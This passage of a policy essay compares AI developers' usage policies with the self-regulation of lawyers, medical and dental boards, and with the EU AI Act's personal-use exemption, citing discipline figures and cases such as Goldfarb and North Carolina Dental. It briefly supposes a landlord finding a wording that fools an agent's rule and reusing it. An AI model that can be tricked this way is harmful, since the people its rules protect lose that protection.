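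The Model Rules define fraud as requiring a purpose to deceive, so a court might reverse an open gift of the flat even if the gift was not clearly "fraudulent". Here the landlord plans to lie to the tenant, which removes most of the doubt. The State Bar of California's *Rule 1.2.1 Advising or Assisting the Violation of Law* leaves less room for argument because it also covers conduct that the lawyer knows would violate any law or any ruling of a tribunal.

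"Knows" is the other difficult word. The Standing Committee on the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct pointed out in a letter to the state's supreme court that the rules define it as actual knowledge. This definition gives lawyers a reason not to ask many questions, and a prudent landlord will describe the transfer to the lawyer as estate planning.

In August 2023 the American Bar Association tried to reduce that temptation by amending Rule 1.16, on declining and ending a representation. Its *Revised Resolution* (2023) requires lawyers to look into the facts before they accept a client, and again if the facts change. How deeply they must look depends on the risk, which is judged by factors including who the client is, what work the client wants and whose money is passing through the lawyer's accounts. The association was mainly worried about money laundering, but its report also mentions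 hiding assets in a divorce or bankruptcy. A lawyer ought to ask questions if a client who has just lost a lawsuit suddenly wants to give money or property to a brother.

If the landlord insists on the plan after hearing the lawyer's advice, the lawyer must refuse the case or withdraw from it. A lawyer may also withdraw for less serious reasons, such as the client insisting on something lawful that the lawyer finds repugnant. Still, Rule 1.16 requires a lawyer who withdraws to take reasonable steps to protect the client's interests, such as giving notice, allowing time to find another lawyer, returning papers and refunding unearned fees. A court can also order the lawyer to stay on. A similar rule for AI companies would have helped the tenant whose AI account closed halfway through a car insurance renewal.

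Suppose the lawyer believed the story about estate planning, transferred the flat, and learned the truth a month later. Rule 1.6 normally forbids a lawyer to reveal anything about the work without the client's informed consent. Under the exceptions in Rule 1.6(b), a lawyer may reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to prevent or repair substantial financial harm from a crime or fraud that the client used the lawyer's services to commit. The remaining exceptions let lawyers get ethics advice, defend themselves, obey a law or court order, and check for conflicts when they change firms.

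The landlord's transfer seems to fit the financial exception, since $12,000 is surely substantial to the tenant. Opinion 20-05 in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinions by IRPC Rule* allows a lawyer who knows of a client's fraud to tell third parties in order to prevent or rectify it, so a lawyer there could write to the tenant about the flat. A lawyer in Missouri could not, because the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* contain no such exception for financial fraud. In cases of physical harm, North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* requires disclosure where the Model Rules only allow it.

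The profession was slow to accept even these exceptions. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers Competing Obligations* gives the example of a company whose spilled plutonium will reach the groundwater and kill people years later. Under the older Rule 1.6, the company's lawyer had to keep quiet because the deaths were not imminent. The bar association later dropped the imminence requirement, and added the financial exceptions only in 2003, after the Enron scandal.

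Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, so the lawyer may not send the tenant a letter claiming that the landlord owns nothing. The lawyer must also disclose a material fact if that is necessary to avoid assisting the client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 forbids it. Other rules, including 4.1(b), may require a disclosure that the confidentiality rule only permits, according to a comment to Maryland's version of that rule, *Md. R. Att'y 19-301.6*.

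The rules for lawyers protect courts more than they protect tenants. Suppose the landlord gives the court a sworn list of assets that leaves out the flat. Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer who learns that evidence they offered was false must take reasonable steps to correct it, including telling the court if necessary, as in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 3.3* explicitly places this duty above confidentiality. The D.C. Bar's version, however, requires lawyers to report a fraud on the court only as far as their duty of confidentiality permits. In California, confidentiality forbids telling the court about a client's false evidence at all, according to Blawg401's ethics column *Candor to the Court*.

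Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also ban fraud, so an AI agent should refuse to prepare the deed too. Whether the company behind the agent should tell anyone is a separate dispute, and lawyers don't agree on it either.

### How a private draft becomes a binding rule

The American Bar Association is a private body, and its draft rules bind nobody until a state adopts them, but it does at least draft them in public. According to its *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, the commission that wrote the rules published a discussion draft in January 1980, invited comments from anyone interested and held public hearings. For the 2023 amendment on withdrawal, the association circulated three drafts and held four public roundtables.

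Each state's highest court then decides what to adopt. The Colorado committee wrote its letter to ask whether the court even wanted it to consider the 2023 amendment, which the association had passed "over significant opposition". Missouri, North Dakota and California differ because their courts made different choices.

The same courts control discipline. The *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the Illinois Supreme Court's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) describes the usual process. Staff lawyers investigate a complaint. If they find evidence of misconduct, they normally need approval from a panel of two lawyers and one member of the public before they can file charges. Another panel with the same mix hears the evidence, nearly always in public. Either side can appeal to a review board, and the Illinois Supreme Court makes the final decision.

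California has a specialised court for lawyer discipline cases, with its own trial and appeal judges. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) describes one such case. In 2016 the bar charged a lawyer who managed an elderly client's trust and had paid about $150,000 of its money to a construction company he controlled. The trial department recommended disbarment, but the appeal department cleared him of all charges. The state supreme court sent the case back, and the appeal department then recommended a six-month suspension. The supreme court disbarred him in July 2025, nine years after the bar charged him.

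### The case against the bar

Under the Preamble, a self-governing profession must make its rules in the public interest and not for "parochial or self-interested concerns of the bar". 2Civility's *Are Lawyer Ethics Rules Effective* reports that some people who study the profession think it fails this test. Some critics argue that the rules favour clients over everyone else, and Missouri's silence about the landlord's flat supports this complaint. Others argue that the rules favour lawyers over clients, for which the classic evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975).

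In 1971 the Goldfarbs agreed to buy a home in Fairfax County, Virginia. Their lender required title insurance, which meant they needed a title examination that only a Virginia lawyer could legally do. The first lawyer they asked quoted exactly the minimum fee on the county bar association's schedule, 1% of the property's value. They wrote to 36 other lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less.

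The county association called its fee schedule advisory and could not punish anyone for ignoring it. But every lawyer in Virginia had to belong to the State Bar, whose ethics committee had advised that a lawyer who habitually charged less was presumably guilty of misconduct. That opinion kept lawyers' fees up, and with them the cost of buying a house. The State Bar's 1962 report on fees had opened with a warning that lawyers were "committing economic suicide as a profession".

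The Supreme Court held that this was price fixing and refused to exempt lawyers from antitrust law as members of a learned profession. The State Bar also argued that it was an arm of the state, but the Court held that a state agency has no immunity for anticompetitive conduct the state itself hasn't required. Virginia's supreme court had told lawyers not to let fee schedules control them. The U.S. Supreme Court left the states free to regulate their professions, though it later held that when members of a profession do the regulating, they are immune only if the state also actively supervises them.

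Critics' other main charge is that enforcement is weak, and they can cite a good deal of recent data. California opened a record 21,205 cases in the year to June 2025, up 17%, while the number of lawyers it disciplined fell from 229 to 154, of whom 69 lost their licences. The Pennsylvania Disciplinary Board's *Disciplinary Board Issues 2025 Annual Report* lists 5,002 new cases, the first total above 5,000, and Law360's *Atty Discipline Hits 6-Year Low In Pa. As New Cases Surge* reports that disciplinary actions there fell to a six-year low. The Illinois ARDC opened 5,586 investigations in 2025, involving about 4% of the state's lawyers, and the court imposed 63 sanctions.

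Older national totals look similar. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* reports 83,073 complaints in 45 states and the District of Columbia in 2018, and 2,872 lawyers who received public discipline.

Regulators may punish few lawyers for reasons other than protecting their friends. Many complaints are about unanswered phone calls or a lost case, and Illinois staff closed 2,666 of them after an initial review. Sanctions also tend to come years after the complaint. California resolved another 745 minor cases with warning letters or agreements, which usually required some retraining or monitoring. But cases that reached California's disciplinary court took an average of 757 days to get there, up from 517 five years earlier, and the legislature has told the State Bar to aim to keep 15% of its jobs vacant. A complainant could reasonably suspect that some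 lawyers avoid discipline because staff don't have time to charge them.

Enforcement is also uneven. Davis Vanguard's *Structural Inequalities Persist in California Attorney Discipline Process* (2025) reports that 41% of complaints in 2024 against California lawyers who practise alone went forward for investigation, more than twice the rate for lawyers in large firms or government. This may be partly because lawyers with no office staff probably miss more deadlines. The finding that accused lawyers did better if they had a lawyer of their own is harder to explain this way.

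England and Wales took away some of the legal profession's power to regulate itself. The Law Society and the Bar Council used to both represent and regulate solicitors and barristers. The government asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the system. In 2004 he recommended separating the two roles, with a new board to oversee the regulators and an independent office to handle consumer complaints.

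Parliament largely followed this advice in the Legal Services Act 2007. The professions' regulators still write and enforce the detailed rules, but they must keep that work separate from promoting lawyers' interests. The Legal Services Board, most of whose members must be non-lawyers, has to approve changes to the rules and can act against a regulator that performs badly. A separate ombudsman handles clients' complaints about service.

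Oversight hasn't prevented failures. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of clients' money missing. The board that oversees the solicitors' regulator commissioned an outside review, which concluded that the regulator had not acted adequately. Clients therefore learned about the regulator's mistakes from someone other than the regulator.

### Independence from the state

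Lawyers reply that they often need to sue the government, which is a serious point. A tenant with a claim against a city housing authority wouldn't want the city to decide whether the tenant's lawyer keeps a licence. The American Bar Association argues in the Preamble that people can challenge abuses of legal authority more easily if their lawyers don't depend on the government for the right to practise.

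In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several large law firms, some of which had represented his opponents. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and federal district judges ruled for all four. Other firms made deals with the White House. The president could damage the firms' business but couldn't disbar their lawyers, because state courts control law licences.

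This is a good argument for keeping control of licences away from presidents and mayors, but a weaker one for letting lawyers write their own rules. State courts are also part of the state, and the Preamble acknowledges that ultimate authority over the profession rests largely with them. Fairfax County's minimum fees also didn't protect anyone from the government. The English system tries to combine independence with outside oversight. The 2007 Act makes an independent legal profession one of the regulators' objectives, and lawyers there still sue ministers regularly. But a minister appoints the oversight board's members, so the system relies on ministers not to abuse that power.

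AI companies could use part of this defence. A tenant preparing a claim against a housing authority has reason to want an agent whose rules officials cannot quietly rewrite. But a lawyer's independence helps clients mainly because the lawyer has promised to use it for them. A developer that is independent of the government but owes its users no loyalty can use that independence for its own interests instead.

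### How usage policies compare

Lawyers' rules are much better authorised than usage policies. A public court adopts them after a public debate, which is close to what Abiri means by integration. Lazar might be harder to satisfy, since the people the rules protect have little part in writing them, and in some states voters don't choose the judges. Still, a court or legislature can overrule the bar association that drafts the rules, while Anthropic and OpenAI each write, adopt and enforce their own policies.

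Lawyers' ethics rules and AI companies' usage policies both protect third parties, and both sometimes protect whoever wrote them. Virginia's ethics committee defended minimum fees along with honesty, much as OpenAI has put its ban on training competing models among rules about safety. The Goldfarbs could challenge the fees under antitrust law because competing lawyers had agreed on them. The provision they used covers agreements, so it would help little against terms that one company wrote alone.

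Anyone can read either set of rules, but equal treatment is harder to check. A study revealed the gap between solo lawyers and large firms in California by comparing the outcomes of complaints against them. Checking whether an agent treats tenants as generously as property companies would require similar figures on refusals for each kind of customer.

Lawyers' rules also provide more independent review than AI companies' usage policies do, though it mostly covers what lawyers do rather than what they refuse to do. A client turned away by a lawyer generally can't appeal. But outsiders can complain about a lawyer's conduct, and in Illinois opposing parties filed about 24% of the complaints in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Discipline Moves Into Public Eye* (2025) reports that about 30 US jurisdictions accept complaints based on public information, including from campaign groups that never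 dealt with the lawyer. If somebody's AI agent compiles a file that includes a landlord's family, the landlord has no comparable body to complain to.

The comparison between lawyers and AI companies is closer on how easily people can leave. The United States had 1.37 million lawyers in 2025, according to Practice Source's *ABA Profile of the Legal Profession*, so a client who could afford a lawyer in the first place can switch fairly easily. But all the lawyers in a state work under the same rules, and none of them may hide the landlord's flat. Users of AI agents have far fewer companies to choose from, but they can sometimes escape a rule by switching, as the tenant did by taking the letter about the housing bill to Claude.

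### One lawyer's judgement and a rule for millions

A lawyer decides about one client at a time, usually after meeting the client and hearing the facts, and can lose their licence over the decision. The Model Rules leave much to the lawyer's judgement. Many of the rules use the word "may", which gives lawyers discretion, and the drafters did not want lawyers disciplined for acting within that discretion. A disciplinary panel is supposed to judge a lawyer's decision on the facts as they stood at the time, and to allow for the uncertain or incomplete evidence the lawyer had.

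A developer writes its rule in advance for millions of people. The agent then has to judge whether a particular request fits the rule, as it did with the tenant's search of the court files, but nobody answers for that judgement as a lawyer would. The agent has no licence to lose, the staff who wrote the rule never saw the case, and Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for what their agents do.

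Mistakes also spread differently. If one lawyer wrongly dismisses the tenant as a troublemaker, another may take the case, while a badly written clause in the developer's policy can lead the agent to refuse every tenant who makes the same request. But a landlord who wants to hide a flat needs only one crooked lawyer and can keep looking until one agrees. Under the developer's rule, the agent should refuse every such landlord, though if one finds a wording that fools it, the same wording will probably work for the others.

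## Medical and dental boards, and the Supreme Court's test for self-regulation

State courts control lawyers' licences in the United States, but doctors get theirs from medical boards. Legislatures create these boards by statute, which gives them public power that AI developers lack. Doctors usually hold most of the seats, though, so a board, like a developer, makes rules for a business in which its own members earn a living. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a dispute about teeth whitening, the U.S. Supreme Court set a test for when such a board's decisions count as the state's own.

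### How a medical board works

Each state's Medical Practice Act sets the requirements for practising medicine and gives a board the power to enforce them, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*. In Florida, the governor appoints the board's 15 members and the state senate confirms them; 12 must be doctors, under the Florida Statutes' *Board of Medicine* section. Oregon's board dates from 1889 and has nine doctors among its 14 members, according to the Oregon Medical Board's *About the Board*. In North Carolina, the governor picks 11 medical professionals and one member of the public, and the legislature appoints two more public members, the North Carolina Medical Board says. Nearly all boards now have some public members. Doctors' licence fees pay for the boards' work, but in most states the legislature decides how much a board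 can spend.

Suppose a surgeon operates on the wrong knee and the patient complains. The medical board's staff investigate, and if they find enough evidence, the board can bring formal charges and hold a hearing, or settle with the surgeon through a consent order. In North Carolina, the charges and the settlement are normally public. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists the possible sanctions, including a reprimand, a fine, extra training, probation, restrictions on practice, and suspension or loss of the licence. If the surgeon is an immediate danger to patients, the board can suspend the licence before the hearing.

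A surgeon who loses before the board can appeal to a state court. The judges generally check whether the board followed the law and had enough evidence, rather than rehearing the case. The patient usually can't appeal if the board drops the complaint.

Sanctions also go into national records, so the surgeon can't quietly start again in another state. The federation alerts a doctor's other licensing boards within 24 hours of learning about a sanction. The federal government's National Practitioner Data Bank has recorded boards' sanctions, hospital discipline and malpractice payments since 1990. Patients can look up charges on their state board's website, but federal law doesn't let them search the data bank for a doctor's name.

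Washington state goes further and requires its regulators to issue a press release whenever they charge a doctor. But ProPublica's *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused* found that the announcements can take months. In one case, the state charged a doctor with sexual misconduct and did not announce it for more than nine months, during which he kept his licence.

Medical boards mostly protect patients and do much less for third parties. HealthDay's *Low Frequency of Discipline Seen for Physician-Spread Misinformation* (2024) reports the law professor Richard Saver's study of 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence made up 28.7% of the offences, and spreading misinformation to the community made up 0.1%. Saver suggests that a system built around patients may be badly suited to harms to the wider public. Usage policies have many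 rules about such harms, so a developer can't simply copy a medical board's rulebook.

### What the discipline figures show

The consumer group Public Citizen ranks state medical boards by how often they take serious disciplinary actions, those that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* reports a national average of 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. The table gives their figures for nine boards. It omits the separate boards that license osteopathic doctors in California and Pennsylvania.

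| Board | Doctors licensed, 2022 | Serious actions a year, 2021–2023 | Rate per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 53,110 | 97 | 1.82 |
| Illinois | 56,875 | 77 | 1.35 |
| New York | 107,789 | 110 | 1.02 |
| Alaska | 5,540 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Texas | 96,058 | 82 | 0.86 |
| California | 155,684 | 113 | 0.73 |
| Pennsylvania | 55,824 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Georgia | 41,659 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Indiana | 32,017 | 5 | 0.17 |

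Public Citizen published a newer ranking in November 2026, covering 2023 to 2025. Alaska, Ohio and Alabama ranked highest and Indiana ranked last again, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (2026). Georgia ranked second to last. It took about 13 serious actions a year and now licenses some 55,000 doctors.

Oshel and Steinbrook argue that doctors in Ohio are surely not 11 times worse than doctors in neighbouring Indiana, so the boards must be behaving differently. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show how much discipline is enough. They concede that nobody has shown that even the highest rate on record is adequate, and a board could raise its rate by punishing doctors who didn't deserve it.

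A low rate can also have more ordinary causes than doctors protecting one another. Georgia diverts much of its doctors' licence fees to other spending, and the board's director blames a backlog of cases on understaffing. A few cases can change a small state's ranking a lot, which probably helps explain how Alaska rose from 15th to first.

The count is sometimes doubtful. The federal data include no serious actions by Pennsylvania's board in 2023, but the Pennsylvania Department of State lists five revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 voluntary surrenders for that year. Some of these may have involved other professions that the board licenses, but it's hard to believe that all of them did. More likely, some sanctions never reached the data bank, or reached it in a form that Public Citizen's method didn't count.

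Tracking individual doctors gives better evidence of lax discipline. Of the 933 doctors whom hospitals and similar bodies had reported to the data bank as an immediate threat to health or safety, only 54% had ever faced action by a licensing board. Of the 9,837 doctors with five or more malpractice payments, three-quarters had never faced board action. The federation warns that malpractice payments are an unreliable guide, because insurers settle weak claims and some specialties attract more lawsuits. The hospital reports are harder to dismiss, because they usually rested on the judgement of other doctors.

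### The dentists and the whiteners

Weak discipline is one danger of letting a profession govern itself, and North Carolina's dental board shows another. By statute, the board had eight members. The state's dentists elected six practising dentists, hygienists elected a hygienist, and the governor appointed a consumer. Under the statute, no public official could remove the elected members.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and most of the board members who served during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less, some from mall kiosks. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about possible harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and its hygienist and consumer members took no part. Its chief operations officer said the board was "going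 forth to do battle" with the non-dentists.

The state's Dental Practice Act didn't mention whitening, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters on official letterhead to whiteners and manufacturers, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists, and suggested that mall operators consider expelling the kiosks. The non-dentists stopped whitening teeth in North Carolina. The board could instead have sued a whitener and let a judge decide, or proposed a formal rule that whitening counted as dentistry, which would have needed approval from a commission whose members the legislature appoints.

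In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, brought a case against the board. The FTC found extensive evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe, and ordered the board to stop sending the letters. The board argued that it was immune because it was a state agency.

That immunity goes back to *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law doesn't stop a state from limiting competition as a matter of its own policy. North Carolina's legislature could itself have given dentists a monopoly on teeth whitening. But when a state leaves the decision to people who compete in the market, the Court treats their decision as the state's only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how they apply it.

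Both sides assumed that the first condition was met. The board argued that a state agency needs no supervision, and didn't claim that anyone had supervised it. The Court ruled six to three that the board did need active supervision, because people working in the occupation made up a "controlling number" of its decision-makers. Being called an agency made no difference, just as it hadn't helped the Virginia State Bar defend its minimum fees. The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position easily confuse their own interests with the public's, sometimes without noticing, but it didn't accuse the dentists of bad faith.

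### What counts as active supervision

The Court described the test as flexible, but named four requirements that always apply:

1. The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, and not only the procedure behind it.
2. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change it.
3. The supervisor must actually make a decision, because an unused power to intervene isn't enough.
4. The supervisor must not be active in the market.

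Under guidance from FTC staff (2015), anyone whom the board licenses counts as active in the market, so a board of orthodontists who never whiten teeth would still need supervision. A minority can be a controlling number. If an electricians' board has four lay members and three electricians, but needs five votes to pass a rule, the electricians have a veto. The supervisor should approve a restriction before it takes effect and explain the decision in writing, partly so that the state accepts political responsibility for it. Regularly advising the board doesn't count as supervision, and neither does approving its proposals after a cursory look.

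States had to decide who could supervise their boards. The National Law Review described one state's answer, which gave a commissioner 15 days to call in a board's decision and then approve, change or reject it. The commissioner at the time was a medical doctor, and she might have failed the fourth requirement if she held a licence from the board she was supervising.

A rule can pass the test and still be unwise. A state official could study a wasteful restriction on teeth whitening and approve it in writing, and the restriction would then be immune from antitrust law. The Court asked whether the decision was really the state's, which is close to asking whether a rule is legitimate but not whether it is good. A rule that fails the test may also be lawful. The FTC staff give the example of a board that suspends one electrician out of several hundred for poor work, which probably does no unreasonable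 harm to competition even if the state doesn't supervise the decision.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. Alito argued that *Parker* exempts state agencies, and that the inquiry should have ended there because North Carolina had created this board by statute and called it an agency. States had been putting practitioners on medical and dental boards since before Congress passed the first antitrust act in 1890. The scheme the Court upheld in *Parker* served California's raisin growers and took effect only if 65% of them approved it.

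Alito also expected practical problems. He asked how many dentists make a controlling number, and whether a dentist who stops practising for one term on the board still counts towards it. A board of accountants would have no reason to favour dentists, but it would know little about dentistry. Industries can also capture a regulator without holding any seats on it, and Alito noted that people had accused the FTC itself of being captured.

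The FTC staff answered some of these questions, saying for example that a dentist on leave does still count. The Regulatory Review's *Navigating the Terrain of Antitrust Oversight and State Regulation* (2015) described concerns that the guidance intruded on the states' sovereignty. Alito was probably right that the test is crude, since it depends only on who holds the seats. But it would have identified the problem in North Carolina, where officials may not have known that the board had decided teeth whitening was dentistry.

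### The test applied to a developer, by analogy

Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies, so the ruling doesn't cover their usage policies and is useful only as an analogy. The Court had to decide when a rule written by people with a stake in the market should count as the public's own, and we can ask the same about a developer's rule.

At first sight, AI developers do worse than the dental board. The board operated under a statute, had to hold open meetings and keep public records, and had a consumer member, although the dentists left that person out. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such statute, describe no seat for the public, and answer to no outside supervisor who could veto a clause in their policies.

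But the Court required supervision because of self-interest, and some of the developers' rules involve much more self-interest than others. OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to train competing models looks rather like the dental board's letters to the teeth whiteners, since an established business is keeping out rivals and giving safety as a reason, though a rival who trains on ChatGPT's answers is using OpenAI's work, while the whiteners took nothing from the dentists. Anthropic's rule against compiling files to harass people involves less self-interest. Anthropic doesn't compete with landlords, and it gains little apart from avoiding blame when its agent turns the tenant down.

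The Court had already excused towns from active supervision for two reasons. The first was that a town has no private stake in fixing prices, and Anthropic can say something similar about its rule on private files. The second was that voters can remove a town's government. Neither the tenant nor the landlord can vote out Anthropic's policy staff, so the second reason wouldn't apply even to a rule with no self-interest behind it.

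A developer can make a strong legal reply that it has never asked for immunity and binds only its own customers. The dental board threatened people who had never dealt with it and drove them out of business across the state, whereas OpenAI can at most refuse to serve someone, who can then try Anthropic. Without immunity, the two companies also could not legally agree to limit competition, just as Virginia's lawyers could not.

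But a company that claims no public power is offering its rules as terms of sale, so it can't also ask people to accept an unpopular rule on the grounds that it speaks for the public. It also isn't quite true that the rules bind only customers, because businesses that build agents on a developer's model pass its limits on to people who may never have heard of the developer. The dental board extended its reach in a similar way by writing to the malls.

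### What a developer could borrow from a board

A developer could put members of the public on the committee that approves its usage policy, including someone to speak for people like the landlord. North Carolina's consumer member shows that a seat on the board isn't enough. The FTC staff describe a hypothetical electricians' board whose lay majority knows little about the board's business and defers to the electricians, and say they might treat that board as controlled by electricians. A developer's public members would need to see drafts and figures on refusals, and to have votes that the company couldn't override.

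Giving written reasons would take less effort. When OpenAI widened its human-review rule to cover submissions, it could easily have published a page explaining why and what objections it had considered. Staff could hardly write reasons for each of millions of refusals, but the agent can at least name the clause it is applying.

Developers might find it easiest to copy a recent reform in Oregon. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Medical Board needs better system to fairly discipline health professionals* (2024) reported that a state audit found the board had no formal procedure for comparing new cases with similar old ones. The board agreed to fix this. The Oregon Medical Board's *Analyzing Board Actions for Consistency* (2026), a draft of its first annual review, identified two points in its disciplinary guidelines that needed clarifying. A developer has far more cases to compare, and could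 check every year whether its agents treat tenants and property companies alike. Outsiders would benefit only if the developer published the results.

Developers should probably not copy the boards' national record of sanctions. Boards share records so that a dangerous surgeon can't escape sanctions by moving to another state. If developers shared a list of banned users, a tenant whom one company had wrongly suspended could lose access to all of them, and the companies would lose their best argument, that users can leave. A narrow list of people who had tried to build weapons might be worth that risk, but only if they could appeal.

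A supervisor with a veto is the hardest thing for a company to provide by itself. The company could sign a contract that let an outside body strike down clauses of its usage policy, and that would limit the company while the contract was in force. But the company would choose the body and could let the contract expire.

A legislature could appoint a supervisor whom the company couldn't dismiss, which might affect some rules in a way that developers wouldn't expect. Active supervision makes a private decision the state's own. If a state official reviewed and approved OpenAI's ban on lobbying, the tenant could argue that the state was now restricting the right to petition it, and a court might well agree.

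## Statutes: the EU AI Act's personal-use exemption and proposed laws on agents

Besides appointing someone to supervise a company's usage policy, a legislature can write the rules for personal agents itself, with a public authority that no developer has. Few legislatures have tried. Apart from licensing laws on who may give legal or medical advice, most statutes that mention AI are about companies and public bodies. The European Union's AI Act largely exempts private people, and the US Congress has passed no general law on agents. A tenant who uses an agent against a landlord is mostly subject to laws that predate AI agents.

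### The tenant under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission, in guidelines it issued in February 2025, lists eight original bans. They cover AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likely result
- score people on their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
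- predict from someone's profile or personality alone whether they will commit a crime
- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- use biometric data to deduce things like race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
- identify people at a distance in public, in real time, for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

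Breaking Article 5 can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

A tenant in Lisbon could have an agent read the landlord's divorce papers and social media posts, score the landlord's trustworthiness, and send the score to local shops so that they refuse the landlord credit. A company that did this would probably break the ban on social scoring, but the tenant probably wouldn't.

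The Act imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them under their own authority. Article 3(4)'s definition of deployers excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations if their activity is "purely personal" and non-professional. This exemption looks redundant, since someone who isn't a deployer has no deployer's obligations, but both provisions give the same result for the tenant. Article 5 could still be read as binding everyone, because it bans the "use" of certain AI systems without mentioning deployers, but the Commission doesn't read it that way.

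The Commission considers an activity professional if it brings in money regularly or belongs to a trade, business or freelance job. Someone who runs facial recognition at their own front door is exempt, even if they have to give the police some of the footage, but a freelance journalist using the same software is not. A landlord with a single flat would presumably count as a deployer, because they collect rent every month. If the landlord and the tenant each had their agent score the other, the Act would apply only to the landlord.

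The personal-use exemption is a reasonable rule of thumb, because people who do something for a living usually do it more often and to more people. Agents weaken that assumption. A tenant with a grudge can now use one to score every landlord in Lisbon in a weekend, but the exemption depends on the tenant's purpose, not on how many people the scoring affects.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows no change to the wording of the personal-use exemption or the definition of a deployer. The amendments added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. These bans take effect on 2 December 2026, and Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains that they cover use as well as sale.

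A man who makes a fake nude of his former girlfriend at home may not be exempt, because the Commission doesn't accept that a crime can be purely personal, even when nobody earns anything from it. He would lose the exemption if his country's law makes the image a crime, so the exemption's scope depends partly on 27 national criminal codes. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

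### How the Act relies on usage policies

The exemption covers people who use an AI system privately, but not the company that sells it. A company that sells emotion recognition software to autistic people for private use must meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although its customers have no duties as deployers. The Commission also expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to exclude the banned practices in their terms of use. The recitals to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards against intimate images, along with filters and refusal training.

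So European lawmakers mostly left private users alone but expected companies to stop them from doing the worst things. OpenAI's rule against classifying people by their social behaviour applies to the tenant in Lisbon, whom the statute exempts. This part of OpenAI's policy has a better claim to public authorisation, since an elected parliament and the member states' governments approved the ban behind it.

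The authorisation is rather loose, though. The Commission was writing about terms of use for deployers, and the tenant isn't one. The company still chooses the wording and decides each case, and the Act doesn't require OpenAI to ban lobbying. The Commission set one limit on enforcement, that checking for misuse shouldn't turn into general monitoring of what deployers do.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. The rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

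### What still binds the user

Fraud, stalking and hacking are crimes whether the tenant commits them by hand or through an agent. Prosecutors usually have to prove some guilty state of mind, which may be hard if the agent did something the tenant never imagined. The landlord can also sue for a tort, a civil wrong such as defamation, harassment or negligence.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Suppose the tenant's agent wrongly tells the landlord's bank that the landlord is bankrupt. If the landlord sues, neither the tenant nor the developer can use the defense that the agent did it on its own. Both can still argue that they didn't cause the loss, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. The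 law creates no new duty, so the landlord must still prove an ordinary tort.

AB 316 also doesn't settle who ends up paying. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 but spends $150. That agent may have to cover the extra $50, and knows this beforehand. Software has no money and can't be deterred by a lawsuit, so the loss must fall on the user, the developer or the third party.

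European data protection law also exempts personal and household activity, but the exemption is narrower than it sounds. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had put a camera on his house after someone kept breaking his windows. The Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover the camera because it also filmed the street and the house opposite. A tenant whose agent watches the landlord's front door could therefore be exempt from deployers' duties under the AI Act and still break data protection law.

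But all these laws mostly work after the harm is done. The landlord has to discover what happened, find out who did it, and pay a lawyer. The usage policy may stop the agent from sending the letter to the bank at all, which is the best practical argument for having one.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

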